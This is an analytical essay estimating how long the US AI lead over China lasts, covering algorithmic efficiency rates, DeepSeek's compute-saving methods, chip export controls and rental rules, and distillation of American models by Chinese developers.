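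A catch-up rate could also fall if the leader stopped its rival from using its models, but the available estimates can't show by how much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets a main estimate of sixfold without known distilled models, and about fivefold with them. Developers often don't disclose using distillation, so the main estimate may still include some distilled models.

Catch-up rates are also too high for any one rival, because Scher's lines follow whichever model in the world reached a given level with the least training compute. A country improves that fast only if its developers keep setting these records or quickly copy whoever does. China's developers have set some of them, including one with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in September 2025. Errors in the compute figures also push the rates up, since a model whose compute Epoch AI underestimates is more likely to look like a record.

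The estimates also cover different stages of training. Ho and his colleagues stopped at 2023 and counted only pre-training, so their threefold rate leaves out the reasoning models that came later. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as they would have with about ten times more pre-training compute. Scher's scores include that gain, but his compute figures mostly leave out post-training. He thinks post-training used under a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he studied, though some, such as Grok 4, used much more. A method that ignores post-training compute will exaggerate efficiency more as developers use more of it.

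The Epoch essay tries to account for this. Its best guess is that the requirement, counting all training compute, falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

Even tenfold a year seems suspiciously fast for algorithms alone. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so that rate implies about a million-fold gain between two models whose designs aren't that different. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains most of the gain. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, and to synthetic text that other models write to teach particular skills. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, through reinforcement learning that now works and new model designs from DeepSeek and Google.

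Patel and Han's *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data* (2026) tests the idea experimentally with two changes. One replaced GPT-2's design and training methods with those of OLMo 2, a much newer open model. The other replaced a 2019 collection of web pages with a larger, better-filtered one from 2025. The change in data made most of the difference, but Patel and Han warn that it would be naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

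Whether progress comes from data or algorithms affects how quickly it reaches a rival. Anyone can download the data collections that Patel and Han used, but the leading American companies spend billions of dollars on data and presumably share little of it. A rival can avoid part of that cost through distillation, by using the leader's model to write training data for its own.

### When the savings depend on the size of the run

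Gundlach and colleagues found that the move from the LSTM to the transformer saved more compute in larger training runs. If so, a single yearly rate can't describe every developer. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. Loss, minus the part that no amount of training can remove, fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is training compute. Ten times more compute therefore helps a transformer as much as about 24 times more (10^(0.093/0.067)) helps an LSTM. This means the transformer's compute advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in compute.

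Most other changes didn't behave like this. When Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer and undid four improvements that researchers had made since 2017, the slope hardly changed. The other exception was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on making models bigger. Two years later, DeepMind researchers showed that the amount of training data should grow just as fast as the model. The old advice wasted more compute as runs grew, and at the scale of 2023 the correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Together, the transformer and this correction account for 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

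*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) had already distinguished advances that depend on compute from those that don't. As Gundlach and colleagues describe it, that paper found modest savings of around 1.7-fold from components such as a better way of encoding word order. It suggested that the transformer was a compute-dependent advance, with savings of 20-fold to 50-fold at about 10^19 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues estimate about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, which is higher but broadly consistent.

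Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses an earlier version of their figures to estimate how fast efficiency would have improved for a developer whose compute never grew. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would have come from the transformer. Under the lead-time formula, a tenfold advantage lasts 23 months at the faster rate and 43 months at the slower one.

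A rival with a fixed stock of chips may not be able to count on the historical rate of efficiency gains, because some of that rate may be a side effect of growing budgets. Gundlach and colleagues show how misleading the rate can be, using one series of increasingly large modern models. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers doesn't grow at all. A rival that already uses transformers can't gain again from switching to them.

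Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suspects that newer methods also help large training runs more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues assume that "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, make training twice as efficient at any scale. Forethought cites two papers that put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold in large runs and find that it keeps growing as runs get larger. Reinforcement learning may also need a minimum scale, because it rewards a model's successes and a weak model has few. Forethought calls the evidence on this suggestive rather than conclusive.

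*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them. A rival with a fixed number of chips would stop improving once new algorithms needed more compute than it had, even if it obtained all the leader's secrets. The leader would stay ahead until the rival got more chips.

A rival state's situation is probably much less bleak than that. To match the leader's old system with a tenth of the compute, the rival needs methods that save tenfold on a run the size of the leader's, and these methods save the most on large runs. The slower rate that Forethought calculates applies to runs hundreds of millions of times smaller than the largest of 2025. Dependence on scale widens the leader's margin in performance, since the leader gains more from each new method, but it does much less to delay the rival in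 reaching a capability the leader already had.

There is also direct evidence of progress at constant compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does far better on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI calculates that this is a gain of twofold to fivefold a year. In its essay, Epoch AI also notes that AI systems had recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and considers better data the more likely explanation. Scher's record-setters are further evidence, because each reached an old score with a smaller training run than any earlier model.

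The experiments that suggest otherwise are small. Gundlach and colleagues ran the final ones in three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips, a model launched in 2017. A 25 percent change in the gap between the two slopes, in either direction, would move the total saving from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as about 36,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test improvements in data, which may be why their total is lower than the 22,000-fold that Ho and his colleagues found.

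Other research on the question is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues mention several earlier studies in which a change of design or training method barely affected the slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too few models to test for dependence on scale. Some improvements may even favour small runs. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering the training data helps when compute is scarce but hurts when there is enough of it.

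### Lead times at the measured rates

A catch-up rate is the best rate to use for a rival state with a tenth of the leader's compute, at least while the rival can read published research and query the leader's models. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, the leader's tenfold compute advantage amounts to a lead of 12 months. At Scher's forecast of twentyfold, the lead is 9 months. The uncertainty is much larger than that difference, since Scher's 80 percent interval runs from 2-fold to 200-fold, which corresponds to a lead of anywhere from 40 months down to 5. If the leader kept its methods secret and cut off access to its models, a rate of threefold to sixfold would probably be more accurate.

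The table applies the lead-time formula to the main estimates, assuming that the leader has ten times the rival's compute, the rival's chips stay constant, and the rival gets each improvement without delay. None of the studies reports the resulting lead times.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | What the estimate measures | Lead time (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Pre-training of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 25 months |
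| 6-fold | Most capable models, on combined benchmarks | 15 months |
| 16-fold | Catch-up progress, 2023 to 2025, median | 10 months |
| 60-fold | Catch-up progress, 2023 to 2025, weighted average | 7 months |

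## DeepSeek: how far a rival with fewer chips gets by efficiency

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has explained in unusual detail how it saves compute. Yearly rates of progress don't show what a developer short of chips does to save compute, because they come from lines fitted through many models. DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and a month later it released DeepSeek-R1, which it made by training V3 to reason at length. R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, at mathematics. Word spread that DeepSeek had spent only $6 million, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice.

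### How V3 and R1 saved compute

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token (a word or part of a word). It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper about running such models on Chinese hardware, reports 256 experts in each of these layers. For each token, a router scores all 256 and picks the eight with the highest scores. One additional expert processes every token.

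A router tends to send too much work to a few experts, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. The usual remedy was to penalise imbalance during training, which somewhat reduced the model's quality. DeepSeek instead raised or lowered each expert's score by a small amount and kept adjusting that amount to balance the load, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains.

Training takes about six FLOP for each active parameter and token. Two of them go on the model's prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and four go on working out how to correct the parameters afterwards. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about

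6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A model that used all 671 billion parameters on every token would have needed 18 times as much training compute. It would also have been a better model, so the real saving is less than 18-fold.

The next method saves memory. As a transformer writes, it keeps a record of every earlier token to refer back to, and for long texts this record takes up a lot of a chip's memory. V3 stores a compressed version that is up to 93.3 percent smaller. This helps most when people use the model, but it also helps reinforcement learning, in which the model writes huge numbers of practice answers.

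DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. But rounding errors can build up, and in one test on DeepSeek's chips they reached nearly 2 percent. DeepSeek therefore moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 additions and left the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result.

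Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't change the total of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but it lets each chip perform more operations per second. Mixture of experts reduces the compute a capability requires. In the lead-time formula, both count as growth in the rival's effective compute.

R1 added a cheaper kind of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek gave the model problems with checkable answers and reinforced the attempts that succeeded. The standard algorithm needs a second model, the critic, to predict how well a half-finished answer will turn out, and the critic is usually about as large as the model in training. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, does without one. The model answers each question 16 times, and each answer i gets a score

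A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

where r_i is its reward. Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

In a first version trained only this way, accuracy on AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). But when DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on a small model, the standard algorithm performed nearly as well as GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO mainly reduces the memory, compute and tuning that training requires.

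### What the $6 million leaves out

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which would cost $5.576 million at its assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections to comply with American export rules.

The hours are believable, so this particular run can be explained without assuming a secret stock of chips. Dividing the FLOP by the 2.664 million hours of pre-training gives about 340 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, which is about a third of the H100's rated speed at 16 bits and less than a fifth of its rated speed at 8 bits.

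However, the price understates what it takes to build such a model. DeepSeek notes that the price excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes R1, whose training took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, about 5 percent of V3's cost. That $294,000 in turn excludes DeepSeek's earlier trials of R1's methods on a smaller model with different chips.

DeepSeek's experiments probably cost more than its final training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more compute for experiments than for final training. DeepSeek also needed researchers and a cluster of 2,048 chips. At $44,000 each, the original retail price of an H100, the chips alone would have cost about $90 million.

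A government estimating how soon a rival could copy a system should therefore assume the rival will need more than $6 million. The rival can skip some of the experiments because it knows what worked, but it still has to own or rent the cluster and employ people who can run it.

### Whether DeepSeek beat the trend

Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3's cost was roughly in line with the expected trend. The available numbers mostly support him, though his company competes with DeepSeek and favours stricter export controls, which gave him some reason to play down the achievement.

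Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and its "speculative guesstimate" for o1 is 4 × 10^25, ten times as much. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, seven months before V3. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, it should fall by a factor of 3.8 in seven months. At 16-fold a year, the median of Aaron Scher's catch-up estimates, it should fall by a factor of 5, and at his weighted average of nearly sixtyfold a year, by a factor of almost 11.

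DeepSeek's saving therefore looks two or three times larger than the middling estimates predict and about equal to the highest one. This gap isn't very surprising, because the compute figure for o1 is a guess. If OpenAI had used half as much compute as assumed, the saving would be fivefold, matching Scher's median.

R1 was also somewhat weaker than o1. The two scored about the same on AIME (79.8 percent for R1 and 79.2 for o1), but o1 did better on graduate-level science questions (75.7 percent to 71.5) and much better on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge (47.0 to 30.1). So even if the tenfold figure is right, DeepSeek saved less compute than that at equal capability. Several other developers also released reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes using several times less compute than OpenAI had.

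DeepSeek's next generation of models relied on more compute as well as better methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them on each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same arithmetic as before, its training took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3's. In DeepSeek's own tests, it was slightly behind the best American models at reasoning, and the company estimates the gap at three to six months.

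The smaller V4-Flash is better evidence of efficiency. It uses 13 billion parameters per token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter less than V3. Yet DeepSeek reports that, before post-training, V4-Flash beat V3.2, an improved successor to V3, on most benchmarks. With enough time to reason, the finished model matched GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tests, although it had less factual knowledge than V4-Pro. The FLOP totals leave out post-training, which may have taken considerable compute, since DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then trained one model to imitate them all.

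V4 is also much more efficient than V3.2 on long documents. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the FLOP per token and 10 percent of the memory that V3.2 needed. Savings like these let a rival run more copies of a system on the chips it has.

### Does scarcity make a developer more inventive?

Many people took DeepSeek as proof that export controls backfire by forcing companies with few chips to be clever. Epoch AI gives reasons this could be true. A developer short of compute has more reason to look for savings, and it can try unusual designs with less risk because each failure wastes a smaller run. A developer with an enormous training run is more likely to stick to methods it trusts. GRPO and V3's compressed memory seem to fit this explanation.

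V3's experts sat on different servers, and the connections between H800s were slow, so the chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as computing. DeepSeek's engineers wrote scheduling software that let the chips do both at once, and they also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. They might not have bothered with either if the chips had been better connected.

But Epoch AI expects, for good reasons, that the developers with the most compute will find most of the new methods. Experiments need compute, particularly those that test whether an idea still works in a large run. Some innovations also save more as runs grow, so they help the developers with the largest runs most. The richest developers can also hire the best people. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American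 salaries are still about twice as high when adjusted for the cost of living. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

The argument about talent is weaker than the one about experiments. 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and that a growing number stay there. Money may not always draw them to the United States, especially if the country becomes less welcoming. But even the most talented researchers can't be certain how a method will behave in a training run that they don't have enough chips to try.

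Copying is easier than inventing. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But Epoch AI doubts that copying can close a tenfold gap in compute. The copier must work out what the leader did and then start a new training run that takes perhaps three months, during which the leader improves again. American companies can also copy DeepSeek, which publishes its methods, and a method that both sides adopt doesn't change the gap. Distillation favours the follower, but Epoch AI guesses that it would not close the whole gap either.

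Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier. The leader's advantage could still be short, because a rival can reach a capability the leader already has without out-inventing the leader. A three-month delay for the new training run would only extend a 12-month lead to 15 months. A leader with more chips can also use more copies of its best AI system for research. Epoch AI thinks this effect is small so far but could become important within a few years.

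### Why hardware gains are unequal

Anyone who can read DeepSeek's papers can use its methods, but the chips behind the largest American training runs are not as widely available. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that the leading Chinese chips were catching up in speed, from roughly a tenth of the best Western chips' speed in 2018 to a third in 2025. Their figures also show Chinese chips falling further behind in price-performance since 2022. The table gives both measures for 16-bit arithmetic.

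| Chip | Year | Trillion FLOP per second | Billion FLOP per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 125 | 6.7 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 22 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 64 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 2022 | 376 | 22 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 752 | 29 |

The price-performance of Nvidia's chips rose almost tenfold in seven years, or about 1.4-fold a year, which fits the two-year doubling that Pilz and colleagues estimated. The prices of the newest chips are partly estimates, so the most recent gain is less certain. Even so, hardware improves far more slowly than algorithmic efficiency does by most measurements.

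Lower-precision formats add to the 16-bit figures. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers can do up to twice as many operations per second with them as with 16-bit numbers, and DeepSeek now stores most of V4's parameters in 4 bits. Existing chips run V4's mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit numbers alone, so for now the change mostly saves memory. DeepSeek thinks future chips could run the mixture a third more efficiently. These gains must end fairly soon, since there are few bits left to remove.

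In 2022 a dollar bought as much speed from Huawei as from Nvidia, but by 2024 it bought 2.2 times as much from Nvidia. If a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute and a constant yearly budget, and efficiency grows threefold a year, the formula gives the leader a lead of 19 months when the rival can buy chips that improve as fast as Nvidia's did between 2017 and 2024. The lead is 22 months when the rival's chips improve as slowly as Huawei's did. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the two leads differ by a month at most. Keeping the best chips from a rival therefore has little effect through the quality of each chip, and the main effect has to come from limiting how many chips the rival can get.

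China has had trouble making enough AI chips. Huawei reportedly produced 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and aimed to make 400,000 Ascends in 2025. By comparison, about a million Nvidia chips entered China legally in 2024. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, can't sell them to China. As of 2025, more than half of the chips that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, made with one advanced process were defective, compared with 10 percent at the Taiwanese company TSMC.

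Memory has become another obstacle, because AI chips need a very fast kind that China makes in small quantities. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 use Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

Huawei's software also holds it back. Developers often describe the software as unstable and badly documented, while Nvidia's has had more than fifteen years of refinement. Over 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western chips. Blablová and Rahman expected China to stay at least one generation behind in hardware for several years unless the controls weakened. China's chip supply is also divided among dozens of developers, though its government could pool it.

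### Bought, smuggled and rented chips

The United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China but has only about 16 times as much available, according to 80,000 Hours. China narrows the gap largely with American chips, which the organisation expects to supply two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. If China lost all of them, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would triple. By the lead-time formula, that would add a year to the American lead if efficiency grows threefold a year, and nearly six months if it grows tenfold.

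Some of the purchases are legal. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, one of the company's better chips, in January 2026, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect Chinese chipmakers. Chinese firms instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026. These cards normally go into computers for gaming and design and fall just below the export limits.

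Smugglers bring in other chips. One network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth, in some cases after replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions that Nvidia's advanced B300 chips were found in a data centre that China Telecom used. Enforcement can work, though. After Malaysia began to require permits for exporting AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

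Renting became the largest channel for access to chips. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with a finished model. If each server held eight chips, as DeepSeek's did, they had about 2,400 chips, more than DeepSeek used for V3. Larger companies have also rented chips abroad. Tencent, for example, has rented them from the American company Oracle.

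For three years, it was unclear whether American export rules allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. Rules from October 2023 barred exports of these chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but didn't explicitly cover a data centre that kept the chips and sold Chinese customers time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes a subsequent surge in chip imports in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, a position that surprised much of the industry.

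On November 16, 2026, BIS issued a rule that explicitly covers rentals, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced American chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that share work count as one, and renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid the limit (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule also covers chips already installed if the owner starts renting them out in this way.

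Exporters need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil too, with exceptions for some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, and a B200 scores 36,000, so the limit allows about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. This is why The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about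 330 of Nvidia's more advanced ones.

At the speed DeepSeek achieved, 750 H100s could still repeat V3's pre-training in about five months. V4-Pro would take more than 14 months, by which time it would be well out of date. The limit therefore restricts frontier training more than copying older systems, and a fixed limit restricts less each year as methods improve. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't use more of the allowance, because halving the bits cancels out the doubled speed.

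Companies may be stricter than the rule requires. Singh reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that sellers have told smaller cloud providers to drop all their Chinese customers if they want more chips. The sellers are also looking for new buyers for chips meant for data centres with Chinese tenants. Amazon says it can't meet its customers' demand for computing power this year or next, so American companies may well take many of those chips, which would raise the compute ratio further.

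The rule is only a few weeks old, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also doesn't affect models that Chinese companies have already trained on rented chips, including any they flew home in a suitcase.

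## The American lead over China in 2026 and the part distillation plays

American developers have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese developers, yet they are usually less than a year ahead. Epoch AI measures the lead with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. Every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

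The American lead is short given how many more chips the country has. Even if China's effective compute grows tenfold a year, the lead-time formula gives a lead of 14 months for a 16-fold advantage, twice the measured average. Most arguments about this shortfall concern distillation, which lets a Chinese developer train its model on the outputs of an American one.

### How many months behind

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and Epoch AI gives it an ECI score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on November 18, 2025, so Moonshot was five months behind. But the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 is wide, from 148 to 159. At the low end, it would have been more than eight months behind, and at the high end, level with the best American models.

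The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this a backward-looking gap, meaning how long ago the leader had what the rival has now. The forward-looking gap is the time the rival will need to reach what the leader has now. A government racing for superintelligence needs to know the forward-looking gap, because its lead begins when it succeeds, but nobody can measure that gap yet, only forecast it. Both gaps change abruptly because developers release models at intervals, and both vary from one skill to another.

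Other estimates are mostly close to Epoch AI's. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the American lead at six and a half months across dozens of tests. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview with Froman (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations put China six to eight months behind after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and open-weight models have trailed closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. This is consistent with the seven-month figure, which covers a longer period and includes Chinese models that aren't open.

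The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, NDTV reports. The institute compared them only on cybersecurity tasks. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites a British government estimate that the lag is about eight months, and another estimate that frontier capabilities now double every four months instead of every eight. If both doubling rates are right, the gap in capability grew from one doubling to about 1.4, even though the midpoint of the institute's range fell from eight months to five and a half.

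### Why some rankings show almost no gap

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 called the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead. The figure comes from a preference score. People see two answers to the same question without knowing which models wrote them, and vote for the better one. The votes then produce ratings like those in chess, where a model rated d points above another should win a share of votes equal to

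1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With ratings of about 1,500, a gap of 2.7 percent is roughly 40 points, so voters would prefer the American model 56 percent of the time. That is believable, but we can infer little from it about how long the American lead is in time, because many people ask easy questions that both models answer well, and a voter can't always tell which of two hard proofs is right. The percentage itself isn't very meaningful either, since adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it to 1.6 without changing any of the predicted votes.

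According to NDTV, Kimi K3 even took first place on a coding ranking of this kind, at about the time McGuire estimated that China was six to eight months behind. Ordinary tests have a similar problem once models approach a perfect score. The American advantage on MMLU shrank from 17.5 percent to 0.3 percent during 2024, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, but by then scores were too high for any model to lead by much.

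### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Measuring by release dates probably makes the American lead look shorter than it is. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and didn't release it until April 2025. A Chinese model that matched o3 would therefore seem almost four months closer than if Epoch counted from the announcement. OpenAI may have spent some of that time improving o3, so the lead may be understated by less than four months.

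ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their most capable models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to the American lead, which would bring the average to about nine months. The two months are the author's personal estimate, but adjusting the lead upward seems right. The adjustment also matters more for a government than for customers, because a government could use an unreleased model.

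In November 2026, several news reports suggested that the lead was growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a possible gap of up to nine months, compared with a September estimate that put open-weight models three to six months behind. It also cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI had delayed releases because it had lost access to chips. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

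The nine-month figure is better read as a forecast of what happens if Chinese developers lose both rented chips and American models to learn from. It can't be a measurement of what happened in those weeks. A backward-looking gap grows by at most one month per month, because a rival that releases nothing still has its best existing model. A gap of three to six months in September could therefore have grown to five to eight at most by November. Artificial Analysis had also changed its index, adding tests on which Chinese models do worse, so the 18-point difference isn't comparable with earlier ones.

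### Why learning from answers is cheaper than finding them

Distillation is an ordinary technique that many developers use on their own models. Black Forest Labs, for example, distilled its best image generator into smaller versions (CNAS 2026). A rival can also distill a leader's model, choosing questions that target the skills it wants.

The saving is largest for skills that the leader acquired through reinforcement learning. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. With GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm, the model learns nothing from a group of 16 attempts if they all fail, because they all get the same score. At that success rate, every attempt fails in about 98 percent of groups.

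The model needs 1,000 attempts on average to find one right answer. Each attempt uses two FLOP per active parameter per token, so the search uses 2,000 FLOP per active parameter for each token in the answer. Training on a right answer that a stronger model has already written uses six. This cuts the rival's compute on this problem more than 300-fold, although the rival has to pay for the answer. Training on a written solution also corrects the model at every token, whereas a reward shows only whether the whole attempt worked.

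Real savings are much smaller than that, because developers choose problems their model can sometimes solve, and its success rate rises as it trains. DeepSeek's paper on R1 allows a direct comparison. The company trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1, and trained a copy of one of them with reinforcement learning instead. The table gives their scores on the AIME mathematics competition.

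| Model | Parameters | AIME score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, distilled from R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9 |
| Qwen, distilled from R1 | 7 billion | 55.5 |
| Qwen, distilled from R1 | 14 billion | 69.7 |
| Qwen, distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 72.6 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0 |
| R1 itself | 671 billion | 79.8 |

A distilled model with 7 billion parameters outscored a model more than four times its size that was trained with reinforcement learning. None of the distilled models matched their teacher, R1. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1, which is reasonable for a rival that distills a model someone else paid to train. The comparison also covers only mathematics, and a longer run of reinforcement learning might have done better.

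Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a similar result from a study published in July 2026. A small model that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples from its strongest model improved from 14.6 to 45.8 percent on a mathematics test.

Distillation has become more valuable as American companies have shifted their spending toward post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimates that post-training took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and projects 55 percent by late 2026. Pre-training's share fell from 67 percent to 7. The leading companies are therefore spending a growing share of their money on training that shows up in their models' answers.

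Distillation has limits, however. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 400*, summarises a study of how distillation scales. With a modest amount of training data, student models that learned from a teacher model did better than models trained in the ordinary way, but with enough data or compute, ordinary training always did better. A teacher could also be too advanced for its student to learn from well. Distillation therefore helps most when a developer is short of compute, which is why it narrows a lead.

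### What the companies disclosed, and what Chinese developers dispute

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic judged these exchanges to be attempts at distillation. OpenAI and Google made similar accusations. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the American companies consider this a breach of their terms of service, which forbid customers from training competing models.

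The numbers in Anthropic's September report were far larger. Five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times. Alibaba alone exchanged 151 million with Claude in three months. Much of the copying concerned programming. ChinaTalk notes that MiniMax, which accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges in the February report, concentrated on coding agents, and that Alibaba targeted software engineering and long tasks. These skills matter in the race because AI research consists largely of programming.

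Anthropic's totals are far larger than the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for its Qwen students, but not every exchange yields a useful training example. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the likely impact of the February campaigns "very mixed". Developers often use a strong model for routine work that many models can do, such as cleaning up data they already have. However, Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detects, so the true totals may be higher. It also decides for itself which exchanges to count.

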